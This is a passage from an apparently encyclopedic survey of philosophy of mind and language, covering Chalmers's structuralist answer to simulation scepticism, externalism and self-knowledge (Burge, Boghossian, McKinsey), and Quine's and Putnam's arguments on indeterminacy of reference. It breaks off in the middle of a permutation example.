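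- My mind lies outside physical space and time, but perceives the physical world and acts on it.

A person could accept any of these claims and keep nearly all her everyday beliefs. Many religious people accept the claim about creation without doubting that they have hands. Descartes held something like the claim about the mind. The computer scientist Edward Fredkin proposed that the universe is fundamentally a kind of computer. If he is right, electrons consist of something more basic, as molecules do, but electrons still exist. Accepting all three claims would change someone's view of what hands ultimately are, but it would give her no reason to think she has none.

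Chalmers adds that the creators designed the computations as a simulation of a world. If all of this is true, then my mind exchanges signals with a computation that somebody built to simulate a world, so I am in a matrix. Conversely, if I am in a matrix, then somebody built a computation that produces everything I perceive, and my mind interacts with it from outside. Chalmers concludes that anyone who accepts either description should accept the other. (If the simulation includes my mind as well, the claim about the mind drops out and the rest stays the same.)

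The step from the matrix to the three claims is the controversial one, because a simulation of a physical process need not be a physical process. Chalmers defends it with two principles. The first is that a computation detailed enough to simulate physical space and time must have an element for every particle, and could turn out to be what underlies real physics. The second is that if a computation could underlie physics, it does not matter what carries it out or why somebody built it. If we discovered computation beneath the level of electrons, we would not stop believing in electrons on learning that its makers had intended a simulation. He adds the condition that the computation must cause our experiences in the right way, because a computation that nobody is connected to is only a simulation.

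So the right description depends on who gives it. Neo thinks he has hair, but his body in the pod is bald. If we are outside the matrix, our word "hair" applies to nothing in Neo's city. But his word refers to virtual hair, which he has, so his belief is true. If we have always been in a matrix, our word "hair" has always applied to something made of bits, so hair is made of bits. Chalmers therefore accepts "if I am in a matrix, I have hands" but rejects "if I had been in a matrix, I would have had hands". The sceptic's challenge concerns the first claim, because she is asking what my situation actually is.

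### The argument from structure

The 2003 paper argues by comparing cases. Chalmers's *Structuralism as a Response to Skepticism* (2018) offers a general explanation of why the comparisons hold. He uses "structuralism" to mean the view that physical claims are true if the world has the right pattern of causal and mathematical relations, whatever realises that pattern.

He adapts a method that goes back to the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey. Objects with more mass are harder to accelerate, gravity acts on them, and they normally feel heavier. Call this the mass role. For a structuralist, "mass" means whatever property plays the mass role, so we can replace the word with a variable. "There is an object with a mass of two kilograms three metres from me" becomes roughly

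∃x ∃φ ∃ψ (M(φ) & D(ψ) & φ(x) = 2 & ψ(x, me) = 3),

where M(φ) means that φ plays the mass role and D(ψ) means that ψ plays the distance role. When M and D are written out in full, no physical vocabulary is left, only logic, mathematics, words for experiences, and a few general terms such as "cause" and "law". Chalmers includes the causal terms because too many worlds would satisfy a purely logical pattern.

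The argument then runs:

(1) Every physical claim P is equivalent to a structural claim S(P).

(2) If P is a positive claim and S(P) is true in an ordinary world, then S(P) is also true in a complete simulation of that world.

(3) So if P is a positive claim that is true in an ordinary world, P is also true in a complete simulation of it.

"Positive" excludes claims that something does not exist, since these could be false in a simulation, which contains extra things such as the computer. The case for (2) is that simulations copy causal structure. Each object has a corresponding data structure, each property has a corresponding value, and the values affect one another and my experiences in the same way the properties do.

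The simulation is an imperfect copy because a processor passes on every causal influence, its laws could have exceptions, and somebody could switch it off. Chalmers replies that we could discover each of these things about an ordinary world. If we learned that a god sustains the laws of nature, or that mass depends on something more fundamental, we would not conclude that nothing has mass.

Chalmers distinguishes the role of mass from the property that realises it. On his account, "mass" refers to whichever property plays the mass role *for us*. If we are not in a simulation, that property is not computational, and a simulated building does not have it. A simulated Empire State Building would therefore not have the real building's mass of 331 million kilograms, and the circuits that simulate it could weigh a few grams. If we are in a simulation, mass has been a computational property all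 along.

Chalmers's conclusion resembles Putnam's suggestion about trees, but Chalmers gives two reasons why a causal theory of reference could not have established it. The first is that causal contact is not enough for reference. Real chemical processes caused chemists to use the word "phlogiston" for a substance they thought explained burning, yet the word referred to nothing. The word "tree", as used by a brain in a vat, might also refer to nothing. The second reason concerns words whose reference does not vary with the surroundings. If "three", "object" and "philosopher" are such words, a causal theorist cannot save the brain's belief that it is talking to three philosophers by reinterpreting it. The belief is true only if there really are three philosophers. Chalmers thinks there can be, because being a philosopher does not depend on what someone is made of. In his lecture slides, *The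 Externalist and the Structuralist Responses To Skepticism*, he uses externalism only at a later stage, to explain why Neo is not wrong about his table when there is no table in the computer.

Chalmers's argument still depends on a view about meaning. Premise (1) requires that we can know by reflection alone that mass is whatever plays the mass role, which is a description theory of the kind Kripke attacked for names. Chalmers acknowledges the dispute. He thinks it is not obvious how Kripke's arguments apply to words like "mass", and he has published another version of his argument that doesn't rely on descriptions. But he gives no reason to accept (1) to opponents who think that physical words get their reference in some other way.

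### "I have hands" in four cases

The belief that I have hands fares differently in different sceptical stories, even if my experiences are the same in all of them.

If I have always lived in a simulation of the whole universe, my word "hands" has always applied to digital objects. Two of them belong to my digital body, so my belief that I have hands is true. My beliefs about the bones and cells in my hands are also true, because the simulation includes them. I am wrong only about more theoretical matters, for example if I think there is nothing beneath the particles of physics.

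If scientists removed my brain last night and connected it to a computer simulation, my word "hands" still refers to biological hands. I no longer have any, so my belief that I have hands is false. (If they had left my brain in my body and connected it there, I would still have hands, but not the ones I seem to see.) Most of what I learned earlier is still true, so Chalmers says that a recent move into a simulation threatens only some of my beliefs about the world.

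Suppose next that the simulation has only ever covered the room I am in. I still have hands, because they are in the room, but Chalmers counts my beliefs about distant places such as Paris as false. Some of them may be worse than false, because "Paris" might refer to nothing, like Le Verrier's "Vulcan". The simulators might also add to the world as I move around, creating a street when I open the door. Chalmers compares this to *The Truman Show*, in which a man does not know that his town is the set of a television show. He thinks we would find discovering something like that much harder to live with than discovering that we were in a matrix.

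Whether an evil demon would make my beliefs mostly false depends on how it decides what I will experience. If it keeps a complete model of a world in its mind, and the parts of the model affect one another as physical objects do, then I have hands, which consist of the demon's thoughts. Chalmers answers the objection that nothing in a mind could be a physical hand by noting that physics might turn out to be mental at bottom even in an ordinary world, and that there would still be electrons if it did. A demon who models only my surroundings gives the same result as the single room. The sceptic can't just stipulate that the demon deceives me about everything, because that assumes the result without describing how the demon brings it about.

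Chalmers concedes that I would have no hands if my experiences had no cause and fit together by luck. He rejects this possibility because it leaves the order in my experience unexplained, and better explanations are available. He also holds that any reasonable explanation of that order must include enough structure to make many of my beliefs true. This is doubtful, because a demon could play me a recording of another person's experiences. The recording would explain why my experiences are orderly, but it is hard to see what in it could be *my* hands.

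### Words that reach outside the simulation

In *Skepticism revisited*, Hanley (2016) accepts virtual objects but argues that they do not defeat the sceptic. His objection starts with words whose reference does not depend on surroundings. A proper name like "Tucson" refers only to the city that the speaker's use of the name traces back to, but a word for a kind of thing also applies to instances the speaker has never had contact with. If "desert" and "city" mean the same inside a simulation as outside it, they also apply to desert cities outside it.

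Suppose a brain in a vat in Tucson has the experiences of someone living in a rainy town, and believes that it is not in a desert city. The belief seems true if it is about the simulated town, but false if it is about the laboratory. Hanley calls this predicament "semantic strangeness", and argues that we cannot know something if we might be in this predicament about it.

In his 2003 paper, Chalmers replies to a similar case, in which a brain in a dark room thinks that it is out in the sun. He says that the brain is in a dark room, but it does not follow that the person is. If Descartes was right that the mind is not in space, an angel could observe that no sunlight falls on a person's mind, and the person could still be out in the sun. This reply answers the desert city example but not "I am not in a simulation", which is false for anyone in one. However, Chalmers never claimed that such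 beliefs would be true. Both of Hanley's examples are also negative claims, and the 2018 argument covers only positive ones.

Hanley considers avoiding the problem by treating every troublesome word for a kind of thing like "water", so that nothing made of bits counts as a desert or a brain unless the speaker's own world is made of bits. He then imagines that the laboratory is itself part of a simulation. Everything on both levels is then made of bits, so my word "brain" applies to the brain in the laboratory. I could therefore be a brain in a vat in my own sense of the words, and I cannot tell whether I am. Chalmers describes the same possibility in his slides, as a gap in *Putnam's* proof. The gap is a serious problem for someone who wants to prove that he is not a brain in a vat. Chalmers is not trying to prove this, and the nested case does not make it false that I have hands.

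### Does anything in a computer have a shape?

Many people object that a simulated hand can't be a hand because nothing in the computer is shaped like one. Chalmers regards this as the best way to resist structuralism. Perhaps we understand directly what it is to be square, rather than understanding it as whatever causes experiences of squares.

Terry Horgan defended a view of this kind in a 2024 exchange. According to Chalmers in *The Simulation Hypothesis*, Horgan holds that experience acquaints us with spatial properties themselves. On this view, a brain in a vat attributes those properties to the things it seems to perceive, and its beliefs are false because those things do not have them.

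Chalmers replies with a comparison to colour. An apple looks as if it has a simple, intrinsic quality of redness, which he calls "Edenic" because things in the Garden of Eden might have had it. Science has found no such quality in apples, only complicated physical properties that cause us to see red, but apples are still red. Experience likewise presents space as Euclidean, absolute and fundamental. According to relativity theory, distances depend on a frame of reference, and some physicists think that space arises from something that is not spatial, but it is still true that some people are six feet tall. So our ordinary beliefs seem to require only something that plays the role of space, in which things move continuously, interact more when they are close together, and cause the right experiences.

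Horgan accepts this sort of account for colour but rejects it for space in a simulation. He proposes "reference-eligibility constraints", which limit what can count as space even in the less demanding sense, and he holds that digital properties do not meet them. One constraint is that the objects we perceive must have the properties in question, and Horgan thinks we perceive no genuine objects in a simulation. Chalmers finds the constraints unclear and poorly justified, and he has argued at length that digital objects are real. But he also needs some constraint on which causes a word can refer to, because his phlogiston example shows that a word can have regular causes without referring to any of them. He proposes that the causes must play the right role, which has the advantage of explaining why relativity did not make everyone wrong about their height.

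Christopher Peacocke questions whether playing the role of space is enough to be space. He imagines a two-dimensional world where sounds can "move" up and down in pitch and interact only if they are close in pitch. Pitch then does much of what a third dimension of space would do, but it doesn't seem to be one. Chalmers responds that if this were our own world, and differences in pitch had always caused our experiences of the third dimension, we would say that we had discovered what the third dimension consists in. He is less sure what to say if pitch plays no part in our spatial experience, so his account of space works best when the role includes a connection to experience.

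### What such a thinker would not know

Chalmers supports his view by pointing out that people did not stop believing in trees when they learned that trees consist of cells and atoms. Gaultier (2023), in *Why Brains in Vats Would Not Be (Much) Deceived*, doubts that discovering one lives in a simulation would be comparable. Atoms are part of the same world as trees, but the computer running a simulation is outside the simulated world and inaccessible to the people in it. Gaultier suggests that this difference may be enough to make most of their beliefs false.

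Gaultier's own test case does not clearly support the suggestion. A man just catches a train on the evening of his 25th birthday. While he sleeps, scientists stimulate his brain so that he relives the day but misses the train. They continue this other life every night, leaving no trace of it by morning. Gaultier has no intuition that the man's night-time beliefs are false, but he does have the intuition that recently envatted people have false beliefs. These intuitions are hard to reconcile, because the man and the envatted people all grew up outside the simulation, so they are weak evidence either way.

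Gaultier then argues that if Chalmers is right, people in a simulation might not be deceived at all. They believe that their chairs are not made of bits. In his view, a thing can be made only of things in its own world, and the bits are outside theirs. He also argues that their phrase "pattern of bits" could not refer to anything in the computer outside. Their beliefs about the ultimate nature of chairs would then be true, and their risk would be ignorance of facts they have no means of thinking about. This is close to Thorpe and Wright's Cosmic Ignorance. Chalmers would disagree about the bits, because he thinks that "computer" and "computation" refer to the same things inside and outside a simulation. If so, people in a simulation can think that a computation underlies their world, and they are wrong if they deny it. Chalmers agrees that there would be much they did not know. In 2003 he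 claimed only that their beliefs would be true, and said he was inclined to think that these beliefs would be knowledge if ours are.

Beliefs about other people are a further difficulty. When I shake someone's hand, I believe she feels it, but a simulation could reproduce her hand and behaviour without making her conscious. Helton (2023), in *On being a lonely brain-in-a-vat*, suggests that scepticism about the external world may therefore be two problems with different solutions, one for knowledge that depends on other minds and one for knowledge that does not. Chalmers accepts that structure does not guarantee consciousness. So "mostly true" has to mean mostly true about the physical world, which excludes many of the beliefs people care about most.

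### How seriously to take the hypothesis

One can also reject the simulation hypothesis as too unlikely to worry about. Godfrey-Smith (2023) does this in *Simulation Scenarios and Philosophy*, and sets aside the question of how many of our beliefs would be true in a simulation. He was responding to *Reality+* (2022), in which, he says, Chalmers gives such scenarios a probability of about 25 per cent. The case for taking them seriously comes from our own picture of the world, in which technology will probably make simulated people possible, there could be far more of them than unsimulated people, and they could not tell the difference.

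Godfrey-Smith objects that anyone who accepts this picture should also explain why anybody would build so many complete and deceptive worlds. Research would not seem to need them, and they would be cruel entertainment. Keeping brains or bodies alive takes a lot of resources, so simulating large numbers of people is feasible only if they are pure software. He doubts that software could have experiences like ours, because experience may depend on physical details of the brain that computers do not share, such as exact timing and large-scale electrical rhythms. Chalmers is more willing to allow that software could be conscious. Even if Godfrey-Smith is right, he has not answered a sceptic whose argument requires only that a simulation be possible.

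He also points out that anyone who suspects she is in a simulation should suspect her memories too, since the simulators could have made them up. This matters for Chalmers's view as well. If a simulation began yesterday and gave me a false past, then on Chalmers's view I still have hands, but many of my beliefs about my life are false. Chalmers thinks such cases are less likely than a complete lifelong simulation because they are less simple, requiring one explanation for the present and another for the apparent past. But a short or partial simulation would take fewer resources to build, so if simulators want to save resources, the simulations in which more of our beliefs are false could be the more common kind.

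## Can a thinker know what it is thinking without checking its surroundings?

Putnam's argument that I am not a brain in a vat needs the premise that my word "brain" refers to brains. The more modest argument against the sceptic needs the premise that I have the concept of a brain in a vat. Both arguments assume that I can know their premises while my surroundings are still in doubt. Descartes claims this kind of knowledge in the *Meditations*, where he suspends judgement about everything outside his mind but remains certain of what he is thinking.

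If externalism is true, it is not obvious that thinkers can know what they are thinking without checking their surroundings. Oscar and his twin on Twin Earth have different thoughts because the liquids around them differ chemically, though neither knows any chemistry. So it seems that either I must investigate the world to know what I am thinking, or I can learn about the world just by reflecting on my thoughts. The first is hard to believe because I don't have to analyse the tap water to know that I am thinking about water. The second is hard to believe because it would let someone discover by reflection that the world contains water.

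The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism and Self-Knowledge* (2013) calls philosophers who see a real conflict between externalism and self-knowledge *incompatibilists*, and their opponents *compatibilists*. Even if the incompatibilists are right, I might still know my own thoughts better than anyone else, since I observe more of my own behaviour. But Alex Byrne points out that I would lose a way of knowing them that other people don't have.

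### A report that contains what it reports

Burge defended self-knowledge in *Individualism and Self-Knowledge* (1988). Oscar cannot make the judgement "I am thinking, with this very thought, that water is wet" without thinking that water is wet. That is what the judgement reports, so making it makes it true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Externalism and Self-Knowledge* compares this to the way nobody can write "I am thinking that water is wet" without writing "water is wet".

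This holds whatever Oscar's surroundings are. When his twin makes a judgement in the same words, both the thought it contains and the report of that thought are about XYZ. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Sydney Shoemaker's version of the point, that whatever fixes the content of my belief that there is water in the glass also fixes the content of my belief that I have that belief. Disquotation holds in both English and vat-English for much the same reason.

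The guarantee covers only what I am thinking at this moment, where "thinking" means just having the content in mind. I could still be wrong about whether I *believe* water is wet, what I wanted yesterday, or a fear I have never admitted to. Paul Boghossian objected in 1989 that Burge's examples are therefore too unusual to explain self-knowledge in general. Burge can reply that a few examples are enough to show that externalism does not rule out self-knowledge.

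But these judgements may not amount to knowledge. Wittgenstein imagines someone who says he knows how tall he is, and lays his hand on top of his head to prove it. His hand can't be at the wrong height, but he hasn't learned how tall he is. Burge answers by appealing to the role that judgements about our own thoughts play in critical reasoning. According to *Burge on our privileged access to the external world*, he holds that they must be immune to "brute error", a mistake made without carelessness, malfunction or irrationality. Perception allows brute errors, because physical objects do not depend on how we perceive them. The appeal to critical reasoning explains why such errors about our own thoughts would be bad, but it is a weaker reason for thinking that we can't make them.

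### The traveller who does not notice

Suppose someone moves Oscar to Twin Earth while he sleeps. When he says "water" the next morning, he still refers to H2O. But after he has spent years using the word around XYZ, and with people who use it for XYZ, most externalists think it refers to XYZ, and that the content of his thoughts has changed without his noticing. Philosophers call this *slow switching*.

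Peter Ludlow found a similar case in real life. "Chicory" and "endive" swap meanings between American and British English. An American who moves to Britain and can't tell the two plants apart could end up thinking about a different plant without realising it.

The incompatibilist argues that Oscar cannot tell by reflection whether he is thinking that water is wet or that XYZ is wet, so he does not know which he is thinking. This inference needs a principle linking knowledge to the ability to tell things apart. A driver who sees a barn doesn't know that it is a barn if the area is full of painted façades that would fool her. In an ordinary area she does know, although a façade would fool her there too. She seems to need to rule out only the possibilities that are relevant where she is, and for most of us, the possibility of having been secretly moved between planets is not relevant.

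Boghossian replied that they are relevant for a traveller like Oscar, so at least he would lack self-knowledge. Ted Warfield accepted this but pointed out that it shows only that externalism *allows* for people who don't know their own thoughts. Ludlow suspects that many of us are such people, because groups of speakers often use a word differently without noticing, as circles of philosophers do with "pragmatism". But someone who visits another group for an afternoon probably doesn't stay long enough for her thoughts to change.

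The comparison with the barn also fails, as Kevin Falvey and Joseph Owens pointed out. If the barn had been a façade, the driver would still have believed that it was a barn. But if Oscar had been thinking about XYZ, he would not have believed that he was thinking about water, because his belief about his thought would have changed along with the thought. So if knowing something requires that one would not have believed it had it been false, Oscar's belief meets that requirement. *The Epistemological Bases of the Slow Switching Argument* examines two principles that might support the incompatibilist's step and rejects both.

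### The argument from memory

Burge's guarantee covers only the present moment, and Boghossian exploited this with an argument about what Oscar knows later. In the form that Ludlow gave it:

(a) If Oscar forgets nothing, he still knows after the switch whatever he knew before it.

(b) Oscar forgot nothing.

(c) After the switch, Oscar does not know that he was thinking that water is wet.

(d) So he did not know it before the switch either.

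Anthony Brueckner denies (a), because people can lose knowledge without forgetting. Someone who knows there is a barn nearby may stop knowing it when she drives into the area with the façades, even though her memory is perfect. Being switched could likewise make Oscar lose knowledge without forgetting anything.

Ludlow also denied (a), for a different reason. He argued that the content of a memory depends on where the person is when recalling it. After the switch, Oscar recalls his old belief that people can drown in water as a belief that they can drown in XYZ. Ludlow thought memory ought to work this way, since XYZ is just as dangerous. Michael Tye offers some support with an example in which Oscar says that he now drinks only water, but that years ago he drank it with gin. Oscar is comparing his habits, which seems to require that he means the same liquid both times. But Ludlow's view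 makes some true memories false. When Oscar remembers that as a child he thought water was delicious, his memory is now about XYZ, and he had no thoughts about XYZ as a child. Brueckner adds that if Oscar can no longer recall anything about water, he has forgotten something, and (b) is false.

Burge replies by denying (c). He thinks memory preserves the content of the original thought, so Oscar's recollection is still about H2O. This fits well with the reasons for externalism, since a memory could keep its content through its link to the original occasion, just as a name, on Kripke's account, keeps its reference through the chain leading back to its bearer. Oscar would then know what he was thinking on Earth, even though he could not tell that thought from the ones he has now.

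Sanford Goldberg thinks the argument does not need memory. Suppose someone tells Oscar about the switches but not when they happened. He thinks "I am thinking that water is delicious", realises that this could report either of two thoughts, and cannot tell which one he is having. His report is still true, but it sounds wrong to say that he knows what he is thinking. Goldberg accepts that this special case does not show that externalism and self-knowledge always conflict. But the case does conflict with the view of Descartes, who expected to know what he was thinking even if a demon was deceiving him about everything else.

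### Knowing a thought without knowing it from its twin

Brueckner responds to Goldberg that Oscar lacks only *comparative* knowledge, the ability to tell his thought from its twin. Most compatibilists are willing to concede this. I can know that I am talking to Anna even if I couldn't tell her from her identical sister, so long as the sister is not around. Many compatibilists also think incompatibilists misunderstand self-knowledge by picturing Oscar as looking inward and trying to identify a thought from features that its twin shares. Oscar normally just thinks his thoughts, without identifying them by looking at them.

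T. Parent suggests that whether Oscar knows *what* he thinks depends on why we are asking. If a sceptic challenges him to state one certain truth, he can answer "I am thinking that water is wet". We can be sure that this is true even if we are unsure what its content is. But if we want to know which liquid he has in mind, he cannot tell us.

Comparative knowledge does matter for reasoning. Boghossian, Burge and others have questioned whether a switch would destroy Oscar's old concept. If it doesn't, he could have two concepts for the word "water". Suppose he reasons, "Water filled the lake where I learned to swim. Water comes out of this tap. So the liquid that filled the lake is the kind that comes out of this tap." Both premises could be true and the conclusion false, because "water" refers to a different liquid in each premise, and no amount of reflection would reveal the mistake.

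Ebbs argues that nobody can coherently use slow switching to doubt her own self-knowledge. A sceptic who tries has to accept the premise "if I am on Earth, my sentence 'water is delicious' expresses the thought that water is delicious", while saying that she doesn't know which thought that sentence expresses. But the premise ends with the same words, so she doesn't know what it means and can't be justified in accepting it. Brueckner first replied that the premise is true whichever planet she is on. Ebbs answered with a world where "water" refers to H2O but "Earth" refers to Twin Earth, which makes the premise false. Brueckner then observed that in such a world the sceptic is wrong about her own thoughts, so she still lacks self-knowledge.

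Boghossian did not think we could accept that we don't know our own minds. But according to a review of his collected papers, *Content and Justification* (Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews), he still believes we do not properly understand how we could know them if externalism is true.

### McKinsey's three claims

If Oscar can know by reflection that he is thinking about water, and if thinking about water requires certain surroundings, he seems able to work out from his armchair that he has those surroundings. McKinsey (1991), in *Anti-Individualism and Privileged Access*, argues on this basis that Burge cannot consistently hold three claims:

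(1) Oscar has a priori knowledge that he is thinking that water is wet.

(2) His having this thought necessarily depends on E.

(3) Nobody can know E a priori, but only by empirical investigation.

E stands for whatever externalism requires to be true of the outside world. McKinsey uses "a priori" for any knowledge that does not need empirical investigation, including what Oscar learns by introspection.

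Whether the claims conflict depends on what "necessarily depends on" means. Burge compared his opponents to Descartes, who was certain that he existed while doubting that he had a body, and concluded that he could exist without one. Antoine Arnauld pointed out that Descartes might be essentially physical without being able to deduce it from what he knew about himself. McKinsey agrees, and gives the example of Oscar's mother. If Kripke is right that nobody could have had different parents, Oscar could not have existed unless she had. Oscar knows by reflection that he exists, but he cannot know by reflection that she did. If (2) describes this kind of dependence, all three claims can be true.

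McKinsey denies that externalists can mean this, because everything about Oscar, including his headaches, depends on his mother in this way. All of his psychological states would then be wide, and externalism would be trivial. McKinsey concludes that (2) must mean that one can *deduce* E from the fact that Oscar is thinking that water is wet, using only further premises knowable a priori. But then Oscar can deduce E himself and so know it a priori, which contradicts (3).

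McKinsey's objection is only that Oscar could work out E from knowing what he is thinking. McKinsey distinguishes this from the claim that Oscar would have to know E before he could know what he was thinking. That would be a worse argument, because people can know a truth without first knowing all its consequences.

Brueckner replied that (2) can be read another way. Oscar's thoughts about water might depend on something that his other thoughts do not, such as the existence of water, even though he could not discover this by reflection. That would be enough to make externalism an interesting claim, so McKinsey has no good reason to insist on his stronger reading.

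A suitable E is also hard to find. Following Burge, Brueckner suggests that if Oscar is thinking that water is wet, then water exists, or he theorises that H2O exists, or he belongs to a community with people who do. But we need to know that water exists and is H2O to produce this list, so Oscar cannot produce it by reflection alone.

### From the concept to the liquid

Boghossian (1997), in *What the Externalist Can Know a Priori*, calls Brueckner's reply to McKinsey effective and offers a new version of the argument. In it, Oscar reasons:

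(i) If I have the concept of water, then water exists.

(ii) I have the concept of water.

(iii) So water exists.

Oscar can know by reflection that he has no views about chemistry, so he can rule out having acquired the concept of water by theorising about H2O. He might have acquired it from other people, so he can conclude only that either water exists or other speakers with the concept do. But he should not be able to discover that by reflection alone either.

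The difficult question is how Oscar could know (i) a priori. The Twin Earth argument applies to a word when the word is meant to name a natural kind, it expresses a simple concept (one not made up of other concepts), and the speaker has no opinion about the kind's hidden nature. Boghossian thinks a speaker can check these three conditions by reflection. But if the word must also *actually* name a kind, Oscar would have to investigate the world to know that the argument applies to his word.

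Boghossian imagines Dry Earth, where people seem to see rivers and drink from taps but there is no liquid. Their word "water" might express a description, such as "the clear, tasteless liquid that flows in the rivers and taps". Boghossian finds this plausible but thinks an externalist cannot accept it, because the word would then express a simple concept on Earth and a complex one on Dry Earth, despite playing the same role in people's heads. He holds that only what is in the head can determine whether a concept has parts.

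If "water" expresses a simple concept on Dry Earth instead, no liquid determines what the concept applies to, so there is no fact about what would make "water is wet" true. Externalists hold that a concept must have definite conditions for applying to something, so Boghossian concludes that the word expresses no concept there. If he is right, Oscar can infer from having the concept of water that there must have been some water.

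Brian McLaughlin and Michael Tye reply that Oscar cannot know by reflection that his concept is simple. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy supports this with an example from Daniel Korman. Suppose Oscar uses the expression "H2O" well enough for others to take him at his word, but hasn't realised that it is built out of parts. By externalist standards, he has the same complex concept as his community. If his twin's community uses "H2O" as a plain name, his twin has a simple concept, even though everything in their heads is the same. The example also undermines Boghossian's treatment of Dry Earth, which assumed that twins with the same things in their heads could not differ in whether their concept is simple.

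Boghossian can resist this objection to some extent, because the example depends on the influence of other speakers and he directs his argument at externalists persuaded by Twin Earth alone. But anyone who also accepts Burge's arthritis case has a good reason to deny that (i) can be known a priori.

### Can the argument teach Oscar anything?

Martin Davies and Wright instead deny that Oscar could *learn* (iii) from this argument, even if he knows both premises a priori and (iii) follows from them. For example, when an argument's conclusion is also one of its premises, anyone with a good reason to believe the premises already has a good reason to believe the conclusion, so the argument gives them no new reason to believe it. Philosophers say that such an argument does not *transmit* warrant to its conclusion.

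Davies and Wright think that Oscar's argument fails in a similar way, though less obviously. Oscar may take for granted that his word "water" expresses a concept, but only because he also takes for granted that he isn't somewhere like Dry Earth. Wright compares this to trusting one's eyes. I don't have to prove that I'm not seeing an illusion before I believe what I see, as long as nothing suggests that I am. But I can't use what I see to prove that there is no illusion.

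Jessica Brown and others object that this concedes the conclusion that was supposed to be absurd, because if Oscar may assume without investigation that water exists, he already has an a priori warrant for believing it. Wright answers that this warrant is weak and lapses as soon as a serious doubt arises. That seems tolerable, since everyone relies on assumptions about the world that they have never checked, and relying on an assumption is much less than being able to establish it by thought alone.

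Boghossian would be very surprised if any argument of this kind failed to transmit warrant. He considers Stephen Schiffer's example: "If I have toothache, then teeth exist; I have toothache; so teeth exist." Boghossian responds that I can know a priori only that I have a toothachey sort of pain, not that the ache is in a tooth. We would not have to believe a toothless person who insisted that he had toothache.

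This is a reasonable answer, but an opponent can give the same answer about water. We would not have to believe someone on Dry Earth who insisted that he had the concept of water. Perhaps he and Oscar can know without investigation only that they *seem* to be thinking something with the word "water".

An externalist who says this denies that (ii) can be known from the armchair, and some are prepared to do so. Mark Rowlands suggests that Oscar knows a priori only that *if* his surroundings are right, he is thinking that water is wet. Bill Brewer thinks that having the concept of water requires being able to pick out samples of it by perception, so Oscar knows about water before he can know that he is thinking about it. Pierre Jacob considers externalism more plausible than any theory of introspection, and says that rejecting externalism for the sake of introspection would be "putting the cart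 before the horse".

### Accepting the conclusion

Another response is to accept that Oscar can learn about the world in this way. Sarah Sawyer argued in 1998 that I can know by introspection and conceptual analysis that I am in a "water-world", meaning that either my surroundings contain water or I belong to a community that has the concept of water. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on scepticism attributes the same view to Warfield.

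The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on self-knowledge gives a more cautious account. According to the entry, Warfield was mostly discussing Putnam's argument and followed Brueckner's view of McKinsey's. Sawyer later denied that having an a priori warrant for a belief about one's surroundings refutes the sceptic. The warrant she has in mind is as weak as Wright's.

Putnam's argument that I am not a brain in a vat has much the same form as Boghossian's. Both start from the premises that a word or concept requires certain surroundings and that I have the word or concept, and conclude that my surroundings must be of that sort. Putnam presents his conclusion as a discovery, while Boghossian considers his absurd. Putnam's is easier to accept because it excludes one strange situation and doesn't imply that any particular substance exists. But an argument can be sound without anyone being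 able to learn anything from it. If Oscar cannot learn from his argument that there is water, a defender of Putnam has to explain how I could learn from Putnam's that I am not in a vat.

Dry Earth also shows how little Burge's guarantee covers. Suppose Boghossian is right that "water" expresses no concept there. Then a person on Dry Earth who says to himself "I am thinking that water is wet" makes no complete judgement, true or false, because the judgement would have to contain a thought he does not have. Le Verrier may have been in this position when he took himself to be thinking about Vulcan. Burge shows that if Oscar makes the judgement, it is true. Oscar can therefore be certain that he is thinking that water is wet without knowing whether his thought depends on a liquid in the lakes, on how other people use a word, or on something he has never heard of.

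## Do use and structure settle what a word refers to?

Oscar cannot tell whether his word "water" refers to H2O or to XYZ, but a chemist who examined both planets could. The arguments for externalism assume that someone who knew everything about a speaker and her surroundings would know what her words refer to. Some philosophers argue instead that even complete knowledge would leave open many incompatible accounts of what her words refer to, and that no fact makes one of these accounts the correct one. Philosophers call the absence of such a fact *indeterminacy*.

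Haukioja (2017) names three central arguments about indeterminacy: Quine's argument about translation, Putnam's model-theoretic argument, and the rule-following paradox that Kripke found in Wittgenstein. They challenge different things, so an answer to one may not work against another.

### Rabbits and rabbit parts

In *Word and Object* (1960), the American philosopher W. V. Quine imagines a linguist trying to translate a language unrelated to any she knows. A rabbit runs past, a speaker says "Gavagai", and the linguist writes down "rabbit". Later tests support her translation. When she asks "Gavagai?", the speaker says yes if a rabbit is in view and no if there isn't one.

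But whenever a rabbit is in view, so are an undetached part of a rabbit and a rabbit stage, which is a brief slice of a rabbit's life. The speaker would give the same answers if "gavagai" were true of rabbit parts or stages. Pointing doesn't help, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at a part and a stage of it.

The linguist could point at the rabbit's ears and then at its feet, and ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one. A yes would favour whole rabbits over rabbit parts only if she has translated "the same as" correctly. If the speaker's phrase means "belongs to the same rabbit as", his answer fits rabbit parts just as well. She can keep an odd translation of one word by adjusting her translations of others to match.

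Quine agrees that the linguist should write "rabbit". He recommends that linguists follow the maxim that a short expression probably applies to something that lasts and moves as a whole against its background. But he insists that this maxim is the linguist's "own imposition, toward settling what is objectively indeterminate" (quoted in *Quine's indeterminacies*, 2013).

A natural objection is that there is still a fact about what the speaker means, and the linguist merely lacks evidence for it. Quine rejects this because he thinks there is nothing to meaning beyond what people could learn from one another's observable behaviour. Externalists have reason to doubt that premise, since they think what Oscar means also depends on the chemistry of a liquid and the history of a word, neither of which shows up in his behaviour.

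Quine had another argument, which Reynolds, in *Proxy Functions and Inscrutability of Reference*, calls his favourite. A proxy function assigns every object a unique stand-in. For example, each physical object's stand-in might be the rest of the universe. We can then reinterpret "rabbit" as true of the stand-ins for rabbits, and "is running" as true of the stand-ins for things that run. "A rabbit is running" is still true in exactly the same circumstances as before. This argument doesn't depend on the difficulties of fieldwork, and it applies to a speaker's own language as much as to a foreign one.

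### A permutation of three objects

Putnam's version rearranges the objects that are already in the world. A world with three objects is enough to show how it works. Suppose that it contains only a cat, *c*, a dog, *d*, and a mat, *m*, and that the cat is on the mat. The language has a name for each object and three predicates. A permutation π moves each object to another one's place:

π(*c*) = *d*, π(*d*) = *m*, π(*m*) = *c*.

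The new interpretation reassigns every name and predicate to match.

| Word | Ordinary interpretation | Permuted interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| "Nana" | *c* | *d* |
| "Rex" | *d* | *m* |
| "Mat" | *m* | *c* |
| "is a cat" | true of *c* only | true of *d* only |
| "is a dog" | true of *d* only | true of *m* only |
| "is on" | holds of (*c*, *m*) only | holds of (*d*, *c*) only |

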